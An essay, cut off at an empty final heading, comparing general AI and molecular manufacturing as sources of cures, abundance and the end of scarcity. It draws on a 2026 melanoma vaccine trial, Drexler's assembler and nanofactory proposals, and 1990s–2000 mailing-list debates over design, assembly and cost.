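# General AI or Molecular Manufacturing: Which Would Deliver Cures, Abundance and the End of Scarcity

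## The promised benefits and the two technologies

Since the 1980s, some scientists and futurists have predicted that a new technology will end disease, poverty and scarcity. One camp hoped molecular manufacturing would do this, by guiding molecules or atoms into chosen positions to build products. The other put its hopes in general AI, meaning software able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. The camps overlapped, and few people in either thought the other technology unimportant. They disagreed about whether cheap, precise factories could bring cures and abundance without AI to direct them, and whether AI could bring these benefits without the factories.

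Much of the early argument took place in the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes nanotechnology, and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, founded in December 2002. The Center depended on two volunteers, Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix, according to WorldChanging's *Revolution in a Box* (2006). The rest of the argument took place on the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for people who wanted technology to extend human life and abilities, and around the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), which studied how to make a superhuman AI safe.

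### From a tumour to a treatment

A cancer treatment that made news in 2026 shows how much has to happen before a patient benefits. Intismeran autogene is a vaccine meant to stop melanoma, a skin cancer, from returning after surgery. Moderna and Merck make it separately for each patient. *What Is a Personalized Cancer Vaccine?* (Feldman, 2026) describes the steps. Surgeons collect a sample of the tumour. Scientists sequence its DNA to find the mutations, then choose up to 34 neoantigens, markers that the mutations create on cancer cells and that healthy cells lack. They encode these markers in a strand of mRNA, which carries instructions for making proteins. The patient's body makes the markers from those instructions, and the immune system learns to attack any remaining cells that carry them.

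Someone has to work out what to make, and then something has to make it, but neither step shows whether the product works. *Merck, Moderna Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk by 42%* (Steinzor, 2026) describes how the companies tested their vaccine in a trial with 1,137 patients. Two thirds of them received the vaccine along with pembrolizumab, an existing immunotherapy, and one third received pembrolizumab and a placebo. After a median of about two years, the risk of recurrence or death was 42% lower with the vaccine. At the two-year mark, 82.2% of the vaccinated patients were alive with no recurrence, against 70.0% of the others. During the first six months, however, the two groups did equally well, so a trial that stopped then would have found no benefit, no matter how capable the people or machines analysing it were.

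This is also some way from a cure. The patients were already in remission, and the companies have shown that the vaccine helps to prevent recurrence, as Shah points out in *Four Implications Of The Phase 3 Cancer Vaccine Results*. It is not yet clear whether the vaccine lengthens lives overall, and regulators had not yet decided on it in October 2026. Drug factories normally make one product in huge batches, but this vaccine would require thousands of one-patient batches running side by side. Pecci (2026), in *mRNA cancer vaccines' biggest barriers to market*, treats this as a problem separate from the clinical results. Even if the vaccine works and factories can make it, it may not reach the people who need it. Gonsalves (2026) raised that worry in *Will Moderna's Cancer Vaccine Be Good for People, or Profits?* within days of the first announcement, with Moderna's handling of its Covid vaccine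 in mind.

### What the two technologies are

In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift about in a liquid and react when they happen to meet. The chemist controls the mixture and the temperature but not the individual encounters. Molecular manufacturing would instead use a mechanical tool to carry a reactive molecule to one spot on a workpiece and let it bond only there. The Foresight Institute's *Some terms used in discussing nanotechnology and other anticipated technologies* calls this "positional synthesis" and treats it as the basic principle of molecular manufacturing. Another Foresight text, *Looking Forward*, describes the technology for lay readers as an automated factory with conveyor belts and swinging robot arms, but a million times smaller and working a million times faster.

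An assembler is a proposed molecule-sized machine that does this work and can build other structures, including more assemblers. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of machines that copy themselves, describes one with a million atoms and perhaps ten thousand moving parts. It looks like a box with a stubby robot arm a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads instructions from a tape, conveyors bring in molecules, and the arm adds them to the unfinished object a few atoms at a time.

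A nanofactory, a later and tamer proposal, would be a desktop-sized machine with its molecular tools fixed in place, like the machines on a factory floor. *What is a Nanofactory?*, by the Nanofactory Collaboration, a group of researchers who hope to build one, lists its needs as a simple hydrocarbon such as natural gas or propane, small amounts of a few other elements, electric power, and cooling. The tools would build small parts out of diamond and similarly stiff materials, and assembly lines would join the parts into components and the components into products. Since one line would produce almost nothing by weight, millions would have to run in parallel. The nanofactory could also make the parts for another nanofactory, and most of the economic hopes depend on this.

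Nobody has built an assembler or a nanofactory. In its 2015 review, *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, the charity evaluator GiveWell found no scientific consensus on whether such manufacturing is possible even in principle. Eric Drexler, the engineer whose books made the idea famous, told GiveWell that his proposal does not include a universal assembler that could make any possible object, a limit that popular accounts tend to omit.

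General AI needs less explanation, since people already know the work it would do. It would read, calculate, design, write programs, plan experiments and interpret the results. It need not have a body, and so it does not by itself lay bricks or fill vials. Superintelligence goes further. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, and Bostrom's examples of fields include scientific creativity and social skills. By this definition a chess computer fails because it does only one thing. The scientific community fails as well, since it is not integrated enough to count as one intellect. (One cannot, as Bostrom remarks, have a conversation with it.)

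Automated engineering also matters a good deal to the dispute. Foresight's glossary uses this term for a computer turning a broad specification into a detailed design with little or no human help. A general AI could do this, but a program without general intelligence can do some of it.

### Three promises

People often use words like "utopia" or "abundance" to cover three different promises at once, each of which goes beyond cheap factory goods.

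Curing disease is mostly a problem of knowledge. Both camps have promised cures, and for the same diseases. The Nanofactory Collaboration wrote that medical nanorobots might exist "perhaps by the 2020s", and that one kind, the microbivore, would rapidly clear infections and cancer from the body. Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company Google DeepMind, predicted in February 2026 that AI would bring personalised treatments and cures for major diseases within 10 to 15 years (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead*). Cheap production would not help with either until somebody knew what to produce. A factory able to place every one of a microbivore's many billions of atoms would still need the complete design, and doctors would need good evidence that the device attacks tumour cells and leaves healthy ones alone.

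Abundance means goods so cheap that cost seldom limits ordinary use. Of the promised benefits, it depends most directly on cheap production, but a low factory price is not enough. A house, for example, also needs a site and a permit. The Foresight Institute's *Providing the Basics and More* promised strong, tall, energy-efficient buildings from molecular manufacturing, but only "building codes and politics permitting". Hassabis describes the future that AI will bring as one of "radical abundance", a phrase Drexler had used earlier as the title of a book on nanotechnology.

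The end of scarcity is the strongest of the three promises, because it means nothing people want would need rationing, by price or otherwise. Some things people want can't be manufactured. For example, only so many flats can overlook a given park. A good surgeon's time is also scarce, though a capable machine might do the surgeon's work. Even where output is enormous, somebody decides who gets it. Bostrom thought that if the benefits were vast enough, exactly how they were divided might matter little, because even a tiny share would guarantee a very long and very good life. But that holds only for people who get a share, and he warned that the builders of a superintelligence might make it serve only themselves.

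### What any benefit needs

It helps to split costs in the way that the Foresight Institute's *The Spiral of Capability* does. A manufacturer pays some costs once for each kind of product, however many copies follow: design, licences, regulatory approval. Other costs recur with every copy, such as labour, energy, raw materials and equipment. If the one-time costs come to F, the recurring cost of a copy is c, and the manufacturer makes N copies, then

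average cost per copy = F/N + c.

Molecular manufacturing is mainly a proposal to lower c. The chapter puts energy at about a dollar per kilogram of product and raw materials at tens of cents. Equipment would add little, because the factory would make its own and each piece would produce many times its weight in goods. Almost no labour would be needed. Products could then be as cheap as potatoes. The other term, F/N, also shrinks when production runs are long, because many buyers share the one-time costs. But the chapter does not forecast the costs of design, regulation and insurance, which it says depend on human tastes and are "beyond predicting".

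This reasoning is attractive for clothing or furniture, where N is large and the product is fairly heavy. The melanoma vaccine is very different, because a full course is only nine doses of one milligram each. At a dollar per kilogram, the energy to make nine milligrams costs about a thousandth of a cent, so a lower price per kilogram would save almost nothing. The money goes into a trial with more than a thousand patients, and into sequencing and design work that must be repeated for every patient. N equals one for the sequencing and design, so a long production run can't spread their cost.

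Each of the promised benefits depends on five kinds of input: knowledge and design; production equipment; labour; energy and materials; and time for testing and permission. If one input stays slow or expensive while the others improve, it limits how much those improvements are worth. Nanofactories would mainly supply equipment, along with much of the factory labour. General AI would mainly supply knowledge and design, along with the thinking involved in office and laboratory work. Neither would obviously supply the time for testing and permission, although better predictions might let researchers run fewer trials that fail.

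### Giving a technology the credit

The claim that AI or nanotechnology "will cure cancer" could mean that people would never find a cure without the technology, that adding it to today's world would be enough to produce one, or only that a cure will come sooner. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, said in a World Economic Forum podcast that AI "will help us cure cancer", which commits him only to the last of these. Bostrom made the bolder claim in a 2003 paper that a superintelligence "equipped with advanced nanotechnology" could eliminate disease and poverty. That implies the two technologies together would be enough, but leaves open what either could do alone.

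Either technology could also deliver these benefits indirectly, by producing the other. Bostrom lists the elimination of ageing and disease among the applications of mature molecular manufacturing, which he lists among the things a superintelligence would probably develop. On that view, people who want the cures should wait for AI, even though nanorobots would carry them out. Molecular manufacturing may also help produce AI. The clearest example in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* of a product it would improve is the computer, and better computers make AI easier to build.

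One way to sort these claims, the removal test, is to imagine the world without one of the technologies and see what remains of the benefit. The other technology stays, as do ordinary factories, laboratories and human scientists. The melanoma vaccine, which cuts recurrence by 42%, would remain without either technology. No nanofactory made it, and patients were already receiving it before today's AI systems existed, in an earlier trial that now has five years of follow-up.

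An outright cure is a harder case. With general AI but no molecular manufacturing, software might pick better targets or find a quite different treatment. It might also schedule those thousands of small batches, but ordinary plants would still have to make them. With molecular manufacturing but no general AI, the Nanofactory Collaboration expects the first machines to make stiff, diamond-like products, and thinks later designs might make soft biological molecules. A programmable factory that could make those molecules seems ideal for one-patient batches, but human scientists would still have to work out what to put in each dose. In both cases, it would take more than six months to see whether the patients do better.

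The answer can also depend on how much software one counts as AI. The Foresight Institute's *Nanotech and AI* describes a program its author wrote in the 1990s that designed microprocessors from a description of their instruction set, work that people once called AI and later called design automation. It argues that engineers with pencil and paper would have no chance of designing today's complex systems. Without any such software, a nanofactory would probably never be designed. If only general AI is taken away, engineers keep their design tools and the question is open.

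Whether the missing technology could be invented later matters even more. If molecular manufacturing is absent at the start but physically possible, a superintelligence of the kind Bostrom describes would set about inventing it, so its absence would only be temporary. Testing whether molecular manufacturing is necessary therefore requires ruling it out permanently and asking what the superintelligence could do with ordinary factories and laboratories. The same holds for general AI, though its later invention seems less certain, because a nanofactory could build superb computers but someone would still have to write the program to run on them.

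## Molecular manufacturing as the source of wealth and health, 1986–1999

Drexler set out his case for molecular manufacturing in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He had presented the medical half in a 1985 talk, *Molecular Technology and Cell Repair Machines*, at a life-extension festival at Lake Tahoe. He told the audience that he had been asking, as an engineer, what technology would make possible, and had not set out to find a way to live indefinitely. In the book, he promised both wealth and health from the same machines, but his case for health relied much more heavily on AI.

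### How assemblers would make goods cheap

Drexler split the price of a product into ten costs and asked what would happen to each. Labour would no longer be needed, since assemblers would build more assemblers and larger robots would join the pieces, even for skyscrapers. Equipment would cost almost nothing, because machines that copy themselves could double in number many times a day until demand or resources ran out. The most useful elements, such as carbon, oxygen and silicon, are plentiful in dirt and air. Energy would come from solar collectors, which assemblers would also build. A factory that fits in a closet would need hardly any land and have no staff to organise, and if it stood in the buyer's home, little distribution would be needed. It would also keep its waste atoms. Drexler expected taxes to shrink too, since most of them are a percentage of the price.

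Nearly everything on this list depends on the machines copying themselves. If they can't do that, an assembler is a very expensive precision instrument, and the solar collectors and digging machines it makes are expensive too.

Some of the entries are weaker than others. A government whose tax revenue fell along with prices would presumably raise the tax rate. The argument about land covers only the ground under the factory, but most people want land to live on. Drexler looked to space for this, where he saw room for a million times the Earth's area, but that would not add land in the particular places on Earth where people want to live. He did not promise the end of scarcity. He thought everything would still cost something, because people would always value "matter, energy, information, and genuine human service". But he predicted a long era in which what counted as vast wealth in 1986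 would seem virtually free.

### The cost of design

Assemblers lower nine of the ten costs. For the tenth, design, Drexler proposed "technical AI", software that does engineering and pursues no other goals. In the formula F/N + c, assemblers lower c, the cost of each copy, and technical AI lowers F, the one-time cost.

Drexler's main example is an imagined spacesuit that is as strong as steel, feels softer than rubber, multiplies the wearer's strength by ten and repairs itself. Before assemblers could make one, someone would have to design its fabric, which has room for a thousand layers of machinery in each millimetre. Space engineers in the 1980s took five to ten years to develop a new system, but Drexler thought fast technical AI could design the suit in a morning and have it built by afternoon. He also expected automated engineering to make space systems more than ten times faster and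 cheaper to develop even before assemblers arrived, and AI to help program the first replicator.

Much of the abundance would survive without technical AI if people were content to own the same things as their neighbours and so share the cost of design. People who wanted goods made only for them could not share that cost. In a 1991 book for general readers, Drexler, Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit left much of the design work to people. One chapter, the Foresight Institute's *Working with Nanotechnology*, follows a small firm called Desert Rose Industries, where Maria, who has degrees in molecular manufacturing and design, helps nervous new designers through their first product.

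The same book applies what it calls "the standard argument" to food. Experiments in Arizona had shown that a greenhouse the size of a tennis court can feed one person all year round, but the method takes a lot of labour. The book argues that molecular manufacturing would make the equipment cheap and that the equipment would replace the labour, so food would be cheap. But the equipment could replace the labour only if it had software that could, for example, find a ripe tomato behind the leaves. A nanofactory doesn't need such software to build the equipment, because it repeats fixed motions on parts whose positions are already known.

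### The figures in *Nanosystems*

The engineering numbers came in Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992). The book grew out of his MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), which he wrote under Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Its first half covers the physics, including how uncertain a molecular tool's position is and how often errors and damage occur. The second half covers parts and machines. GiveWell lists the performance Drexler calculated, including these figures:

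| Capability | Calculated figure | In ordinary terms |
|---|---|---|
| Placing reactive molecules | to about 0.1 nanometres | roughly the width of a hydrogen atom |
| Speed of one molecular tool | over 1 million operations a second | a billion in under 17 minutes |
| Assembling a 1 kg object | under 10,000 seconds | under 2 hours 47 minutes |
| Strength of large parts | over 50 billion pascals | roughly 100 times structural steel |
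| Computing | 10 million billion instructions a second per watt | on about the power of a night light |
| Doubling the stock of production equipment | under 10,000 seconds | more than eight times a day |

The factory behind these figures takes in a solution of small organic molecules, sorts them, and assembles them in ten stages, with larger machines at each stage. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* puts the time to make a one-kilogram object about 20 centimetres across at about an hour. If such a factory weighed about a kilogram and could make all its own parts, it could copy itself in about the same time.

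The last row of the table matters most for wealth. It gives a doubling time, the time a stock of machines needs to produce as much machinery as it already contains. If the doubling time is T, then

mass after time t = starting mass × 2^(t/T).

With a doubling time T of 10,000 seconds, one kilogram of factory becomes about 400 kilograms after a day, 160 tonnes after two days and more than 60,000 tonnes after three. Supplying the feedstock and electricity would become difficult long before then. But the economic argument for cheap equipment could hold even if Drexler's speed were far off, as long as the machines could copy themselves at all. If the doubling time were a month, one kilogram would still become about four tonnes in a year and tens of millions of tonnes in three.

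Every figure in the table is a calculation. Experimenters had moved single atoms, most famously when IBM researchers used them to spell the company's name, but arranging atoms on a flat surface falls far short of building a machine that builds other machines. In a later review, the US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but did not accept them as a reliable guide to what future factories could do.

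### Repairing cells

Drexler's medical argument starts from the claim that illness, injury and old age all result from badly arranged atoms. Surgeons can see a problem and plan what to do, but their blades are so coarse that each cut destroys thousands of cells. Drug molecules are small enough for the task, but they move at random until they hit something. A cell repair machine would work at the scale of a drug molecule, with something like a surgeon's ability to plan.

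A cell repair machine would have to reach the cell, recognise the damaged part, take it apart, build a replacement and install it. Drexler pointed to a natural example of each step. White blood cells travel through tissue, antibodies recognise molecules by touch, and digestive enzymes take molecules apart. Dividing cells rebuild everything a cell contains, and the parts of the T4 virus assemble themselves in solution.

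His best worked example is DNA repair. Suppose damage has changed one in every million letters of the DNA in each of three cells. A repair machine compares the three copies and, wherever one differs from the other two, changes it to match them. This goes wrong only if two copies have changed at the same spot, and the chance of that at any given spot is about one in a million million. A person's DNA has roughly three billion letters, so the machine would probably repair all of it without a mistake. With five copies, the chance of an error at any one spot falls to about one in a million million million.

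The machine can do this without information about what the gene does, so here manufacturing can substitute for medical knowledge. But the method only detects differences between cells. An inherited mutation is present in every cell of the body, so comparing cells would not reveal it. To fix it, the machine would need a record of the healthy gene, and someone would first have to work out which version was healthy.

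Drexler saw this problem. He wrote that repair machines with broad abilities "seem easier to build than to program", because the programs would have to cover hundreds of kinds of cell and hundreds of thousands of kinds of molecule. He proposed a way to shrink the task. A liver can be diseased in countless ways, but healthy livers are all fairly similar, so a machine programmed with the healthy range could correct any departure from it, even if nobody had identified the disease.

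He relied on AI for the rest. He wrote that a pessimist might expect biologists and engineers with good molecular tools to need a hundred years to build and program advanced repair machines, and that a really committed pessimist might say a million years. Even in the second case, he argued, technical AI working a million times faster than people would finish in a year.

That holds only if the whole job is thinking. Suppose the job takes a hundred years, with ninety spent thinking and ten spent waiting for cells to grow and patients to recover or relapse. Thinking a million times faster cuts the ninety years to about 47 minutes, but the ten years of waiting remain. Drexler expected assemblers to make far better instruments, which might shorten the waiting, but he had no way to calculate by how much.

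He thought cancer would be among the easier cases, since a device need "merely recognize and destroy" one kind of cell. Recognising those cells is a large part of the difficulty. Even the melanoma vaccine, made to match each patient's tumour, prevents fewer than half of recurrences. A machine able to read the DNA inside each cell would have much more information than the immune system has, but somebody would still have to decide which mutations justify destroying a cell.

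Popular versions went further than Drexler. *Cell Repair Machines III* (1988), a captioned picture from the Foresight Institute, promised "no more guesswork, uncertain cures, or untreatable organic conditions". Drexler thought that if a stroke had destroyed the tissue that held a memory, machines could grow new tissue but could not restore the memory. He also thought many mental problems had little to do with the health of nerve cells.

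### An artificial red blood cell

Robert Freitas, of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, used the general idea to design specific devices. His *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999) credits *Engines of Creation* and quotes the view that medicine must "catch up" with the body, which is a molecular machine. The respirocyte, his design for an artificial red blood cell, is a good test of how far medicine could advance through better manufacturing alone.

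Reason's *Nanotechnology*, a report on a 2004 conference where Freitas spoke, describes the respirocyte design as a sapphire shell of 18 billion precisely arranged atoms that stores oxygen under pressure. Rotors sort oxygen from carbon dioxide, and an onboard computer controls the device. Freitas calculated that five cubic centimetres of respirocytes, about a teaspoonful, could keep a person alive for four hours after their heart stopped.

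The respirocyte depends almost entirely on molecular manufacturing, because nobody could make one with ordinary chemistry and a single molecular tool would be far too slow. Placing a million atoms a second, the tool would need five hours to build one respirocyte. If each is about a micron across, a teaspoonful contains several trillion, so a single dose would take billions of years. A factory with the output Drexler calculated, a kilogram in under three hours, could make those few grams in about a minute.

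The respirocyte would need little new medical knowledge. Physiologists already know how much oxygen tissues use, and that blood picks it up in the lungs and releases it elsewhere, so Freitas could specify what the device should do without discovering anything about disease. Only tests could show whether the body would tolerate trillions of sapphire particles, and how they would leave it afterwards. The respirocyte also wouldn't cure anything, but would give doctors four hours to restart the heart and treat whatever stopped it. A general cell repair machine would need much more new medical knowledge. Even if a factory could make the hardware by the kilogram, most of the work of making it useful would remain.

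### Prices, genies and wages

Two critics on the Extropians mailing list, Robin Hanson and Lyle Burkhead, largely questioned the economics rather than the chemistry. In *The Singularity and Nanotechnology*, Hanson (1996) wrote, "All prices are relative". He asked enthusiasts to stop talking about an "effectively zero price" and say which price would become much smaller than which other price. For example, if furniture becomes a thousand times cheaper and a lawyer's hourly fee stays the same, an hour of the lawyer's time costs a thousand times as much furniture as before. Hanson thought the simplest forecast was Burkhead's, in which factories still have investors, costly equipment and specialists with rare skills. He put the burden of proof on anyone who expected something else.

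Two days later Hanson discussed the matter with Dan Clemmensen, who thought molecular manufacturing would almost eliminate the cost advantage of mass production. Clemmensen suggested that people might swap designs like recipes, and that each improvement in the technology would speed up the next. In *Re: The Singularity and Nanotechnology* (1996), Hanson replied that physical production was already a small part of the economy, about 15% of US GDP as he recalled. He wrote that feedback guarantees change at some speed, but not at a high speed, because designing, testing, tuning and marketing all take "time and intelligence". Good free designs might eventually spread, he thought, but by then private ones might be far better and worth paying for. When Clemmensen imagined dropping out of society and spending almost no time on the mechanics of living, Hanson answered that such an easy life would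 need intelligent machines.

Others on the list agreed that design would be difficult. In late 1998 Billy Brown, a regular contributor, argued that even a fairly specialised assembler would have more components than a space shuttle. He expected progress in "baby steps" until someone solved the design problem.

Burkhead's attack was more radical. He ran a website called Geniebusters, named after the "genie machine" in *Engines of Creation*, an AI with assemblers, energy and materials that makes whatever its owner asks for. In *Re: Geniebusters*, Burkhead (1999) argued that the real marvel in Drexler's story was that something as intelligent as a person would work for free, rather than that atoms could be controlled.

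No one would believe, he wrote, that he could call in the head of Exxon, order a pipeline from his own back yard to the Saudi oil fields, and have Exxon drop everything to build it. He asked why a tiny Exxon, with employees the size of mites or nanobots with human intelligence, would take orders that the real one would refuse. He argued that robots able to put up a skyscraper by themselves are in effect a building contractor, and that somebody has to program them if they are automatons or pay them if they are agents. He accepted that nanosystems and AI might both exist, and concluded that "Molecular manufacturing without Genies is just agribusiness."

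In *Re: Geniebusters* (1999), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was then writing about how to build a superhuman AI, called this a straw man and told Burkhead to argue with *Nanosystems* instead of a popular book. He followed with a point-by-point reply, which Lorrey (1999) quoted and extended under the same title. Yudkowsky argued that if people have to program the robots, they have to do it only once, and can then build ten million skyscrapers as easily as one. He said that by Burkhead's reasoning, nobody could have the web browser Netscape Navigator on a home computer, since it took a whole company to write it. He thought genie machines were unnecessary because material goods would have the same economics as information.

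This answer works well for anything people want in identical copies. It works less well for skyscrapers, which stand on different ground and belong to clients with different wishes, so part of each design has to start again. Mike Lorrey hoped software would handle this, with the user setting goals and the program working out the design, tooling and materials. He also thought prices could survive, because he expected owners of nanotech designs to protect them much as a proposed "suicide gene" would stop improved crops from reproducing outside the seed company's control.

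Burkhead's claim about pay found less support. Lorrey replied that people want wages because evolution gave them families to house and feed, and that an AI need not share those motives. If an AI did charge, it would charge for electricity and computer hardware, and because AIs are easy to copy, the supply of their labour would drive the price down. Yudkowsky likewise held that selfishness has nothing to do with intelligence, though he agreed that past a certain point nobody could give an AI orders.

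Brown (1999), in *Geniebusters*, had already objected more simply that programs without any inner life kept managing tasks that people had once thought required one. He expected the same in automated manufacturing, where such a program would design a skyscraper without wanting anything. Even so, Brown accepted Burkhead's main thesis that inventing nanotechnology would not by itself bring genie machines and "the end of economics".

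### Plenty from robots

If cheap goods depend so much on machines that can work unsupervised, perhaps those machines could use ordinary tools to make the goods. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, reviewed *Engines of Creation* for *Technology Review* in 1986. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he described a world of plenty that hardly needed assemblers.

Moravec began with a problem that the greenhouse argument leaves out. Carnegie Mellon had produced desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but roboticists could build only a complicated and unreliable machine to move the pieces. He thought the main obstacle was a lack of computing power, and forecast four generations of general-purpose robots. The first, in 2000–2010, would have about the brainpower of a reptile and follow fixed programs. In the 2010s mammal-like robots would learn from their mistakes,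 and in the 2020s primate-like robots would rehearse tasks in simulation before trying them. By 2040 robots would reason like people and accept instructions as general as "earn a living" or "make more robots". The first forecast was too optimistic, since no cheap general-purpose household robot arrived by 2010.

These robots would use existing factory methods (moulding, casting, milling and assembly), along with machines that build up objects in layers. Moravec mentioned molecular precision as a later refinement of the layering. He gave no doubling time, and robots that mine ore and cast metal would surely multiply more slowly than Drexler's factories, though they could also do farm work such as picking tomatoes. He also expected automated research to produce a medical solution for every complaint, but he proposed no mechanism comparable to cell repair.

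Moravec had addressed Burkhead's point about wages six years earlier, writing that "a robot can be constructed to enjoy the role." He worried more about the people. If robots took over farming and manufacturing, consumers' spending would accumulate with the owners, and in the extreme case robots would fill warehouses with goods that nobody could afford. Robot services would be "inexpensive, but not free", so people would still need an income. James Albus of the National Bureau of Standards proposed giving every citizen stock in trusts that owned the automated industries. Moravec suggested taxing the robot companies and paying out the money as social security, with a retirement age that fell gradually towards birth.

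## The dispute of July 2000: is nanotechnology useful without AI?

Moravec thought ordinary tools would produce abundance once robots were clever enough to use them. Dan Fabulich, a member of the Extropians list, was more pessimistic in *No nanotech before AI* (2000). People had long had ordinary tools but still had no robots that could do the work, so he saw no reason why far smaller tools should help. His message of 11 July started a debate that lasted several days, mostly under the title *Re: No nanotech before AI*. The people who replied tried to distinguish what cheap, precise factories could do alone from what they could do only with AI.

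### Tools without builders

After thinking again about Burkhead's Geniebusters website, Fabulich still thought Burkhead was wrong about wages, because paying an AI is nothing like paying an economy full of hungry people. He also expected battleships to be cheap once somebody had programmed nanobots to build one. But one of Burkhead's questions bothered him. Burkhead had asked whether anyone could think of a system, of any size, that can take anything apart while recording what it removes, layer by layer. Fabulich answered that people do this by hand when they have no blueprints, but that nobody has automated it.

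He saw the same gap in construction. Builders have all the tools they need to build a skyscraper, and computers already control some manipulators. Yet nobody leaves a pile of metal and concrete at a site and tells robots to build a skyscraper from the blueprints, and robots don't build other robots this way either.

Drexler had described something very similar on a small scale in *Engines of Creation*, in a passage John Clark (1996) had summarised for the list. A tiny computer holding the plans for a rocket engine sits in a tank of fluid full of assemblers. Some assemblers stick to the computer, receive instructions and catch others, until they form a scaffold in the shape of the engine. The operator drains the tank and pumps in fuel and carbon, and a few hours later the engine is finished.

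Fabulich had once thought that the first computer-controlled assembler would create a huge market in designs, but he now expected its owners to face the same limits as the owners of ordinary robots. He argued that until engineers could automate the construction of a building with conventional robots, they should not expect to automate the construction of any interesting large structure with assemblers.

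He considered that perhaps nobody had automated construction because the payoff was too small, and that a machine that could copy any object would attract much more money. But he wondered how investors would earn a return on a machine that could also copy itself. Even with the money, he expected nanotechnology to progress at the pace of robotics, "unstoppably, but gradually". He thought an AI far cleverer than people could solve the problem, so he called AI "the enabling technology for nanotech". He therefore believed that nobody could use nanotechnology to reach immortality before AI arrived.

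Fabulich also titled his message *Nanotech w/out AI will be slow*, and his argument supports that title better than the first. If robotics advances gradually, ordinary programmers might eventually automate the building of skyscrapers and rocket engines without creating a general AI. He had also assumed that building with molecules takes as much intelligence as building with steel beams.

### Atoms and parts

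Clark thought this assumption was badly wrong. He had argued for years that an assembly-line worker needs far more brainpower than an assembler would, and his *SCI and ECON Nanotech* (1996) contains an early version of the argument. On 13 July he posted the argument again as a list of six reasons, and Fabulich answered each one about an hour later.

| Clark's reason | Fabulich's answer |
|---|---|
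| Atoms are very cheap, but factory parts are expensive. | Steel beams are cheap too, compared with a finished building. |
| There are at most 92 kinds of atom, and about 20 in most real objects. A factory uses thousands or millions of kinds of part. | Drexler's own designs use levers, struts, bearings and rivets, because thinking in parts makes the problem simpler. |
| Nobody can damage an atom, but every kind of part is fragile in its own way. | The bonds between atoms break under stress, as Drexler discusses at length. |
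| Any two hydrogen atoms are identical, but no two factory parts are. | Beams can be so alike that the differences don't matter, and robots still can't build with them. |
| A rod can be 27 or 28 atoms long, but never 27.56. | Knowing each beam's length to within 1% would not make a building much easier. |
| Atoms join in only a few ways, like Lego. A windscreen has to fit its frame, which takes great skill. | Organic chemistry is far more complicated than Lego. |

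Fabulich's best question was why robots couldn't build from nearly perfect beams. Clark replied that real parts are never perfect enough. He wrote that workers on a car assembly line spend more time banging, warping and shoving parts into place than on anything else, and that they have to do it differently on every car. If parts had been identical, engineers could have recorded a robot hand's movements on one car and replayed them on the next, and car factories would have needed no workers by the 1950s.

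He also pointed out that a human body is far more complex than a car, yet an embryo grows in the womb with no intelligence guiding it. The same DNA works repeatedly because each protein folds into the same intricate shape every time. He wrote that "the fundamental difference between a car factory and a womb is the size of ..."

Clark was right about the inside of a nanofactory, where fixed motions are enough as long as every part is identical. His argument is a little weaker for bigger parts, because small differences could appear as a factory joins parts into components and components into products. The writer Damien Broderick raised this problem in 1996. Clark had answered that a factory should stop adding stages before the parts began to differ, and he guessed that it would have fewer than ten.

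The womb is a weaker example than Clark suggested. No thinking is needed while a body grows, but its instructions took billions of years to evolve, and the womb keeps the embryo warm, fed and sheltered. An embryo therefore shows that a builder can work without intelligence if the design already exists and the surroundings are controlled. Clark accepted the first condition, granting in a passage Hanson quoted that complicated machines would be as hard to design as ever without AI.

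### Hanson's bridge

Clark had posted his list in reply to Hanson, who wanted to know what happens when the product, such as a bridge, has to stand outdoors. Hanson doubted that anyone could hand the plans to a cloud of "nanodust", point to a site and wait. He argued that both designing and assembling things take intelligence.

Two members of the list answered that afternoon. Robert Bradbury asked how Hanson would measure the IQ of a bacterium, which builds copies of itself without thinking. He argued that parts can assemble themselves if someone shakes them together long enough, much as a collapsed cardboard file box pops into shape with some pushing and pulling. The hard part, he said, is designing pieces that will do this. He mentioned a program, from Brandeis University as he recalled, that designed simple mechanical structures by varying them at random and keeping whatever worked. He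 concluded that most of the intelligence lay in recognising a part that works.

Hal Finney, who said he had never built anything more complex than a dog house, blamed the difficulty of construction on imperfections in the surroundings, the materials and the builder's technique. Nanotechnology might remove the last two. With perfect parts and atomic precision, a machine could attach each piece by rote, check the result and discard any failures. House builders deal with imperfect surroundings by pouring a foundation, which gives them a smooth, stable surface to build on, and Finney thought something similar might work for many nanotech projects.

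Hanson thought both men were describing a trade-off among three things: design intelligence, the thinking needed to decide what to build and how; assembly intelligence, the thinking needed while building it; and control over the conditions in which the work takes place. He agreed that more of one can make up for less of another, at least to some degree, but pointed out that the substitution might not be worthwhile and that nobody had shown how far it could go.

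Prefabricated housing is an example of such a trade. A firm builds the walls on level benches in a dry factory, so the crew on the site needs less skill. In return, the firm pays for a factory and lorries, and its designers have to plan every joint in advance. Someone still has to decide what to do if the crew finds an old well under the plot.

The next day Chris Hibbert extended the bridge example. Nanodust would lack the information needed to site the bridge, sink the pillars to the right depth, allow for the local wind and traffic, or connect the road in the right place. Someone also has to choose between a deeper channel for ships and a wider one. A car is different because an assembler could require a level concrete pad before it started. The car may be more complicated inside than the bridge, but building it requires little of its surroundings.

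Most of Hibbert's questions are about design. Engineers and surveyors answer them before digging starts, and could still do so if nanomachines did the digging. Nanomachines would make the bridge much cheaper to build but hardly any cheaper to plan. The problems that need assembly intelligence come up during construction, such as when the riverbed is softer than the surveyors expected.

The distinction also applies to medicine, which nobody in this part of the thread discussed. A respirocyte is like Hibbert's car, since a factory could build every copy the same way under the same conditions. A cell repair machine is more like the bridge crew. A factory could build the machine by rote, but it would have to work inside cells that were each damaged differently. So the most ambitious medical uses of nanotechnology would need assembly intelligence even if manufacturing needed none.

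### Who would design the products

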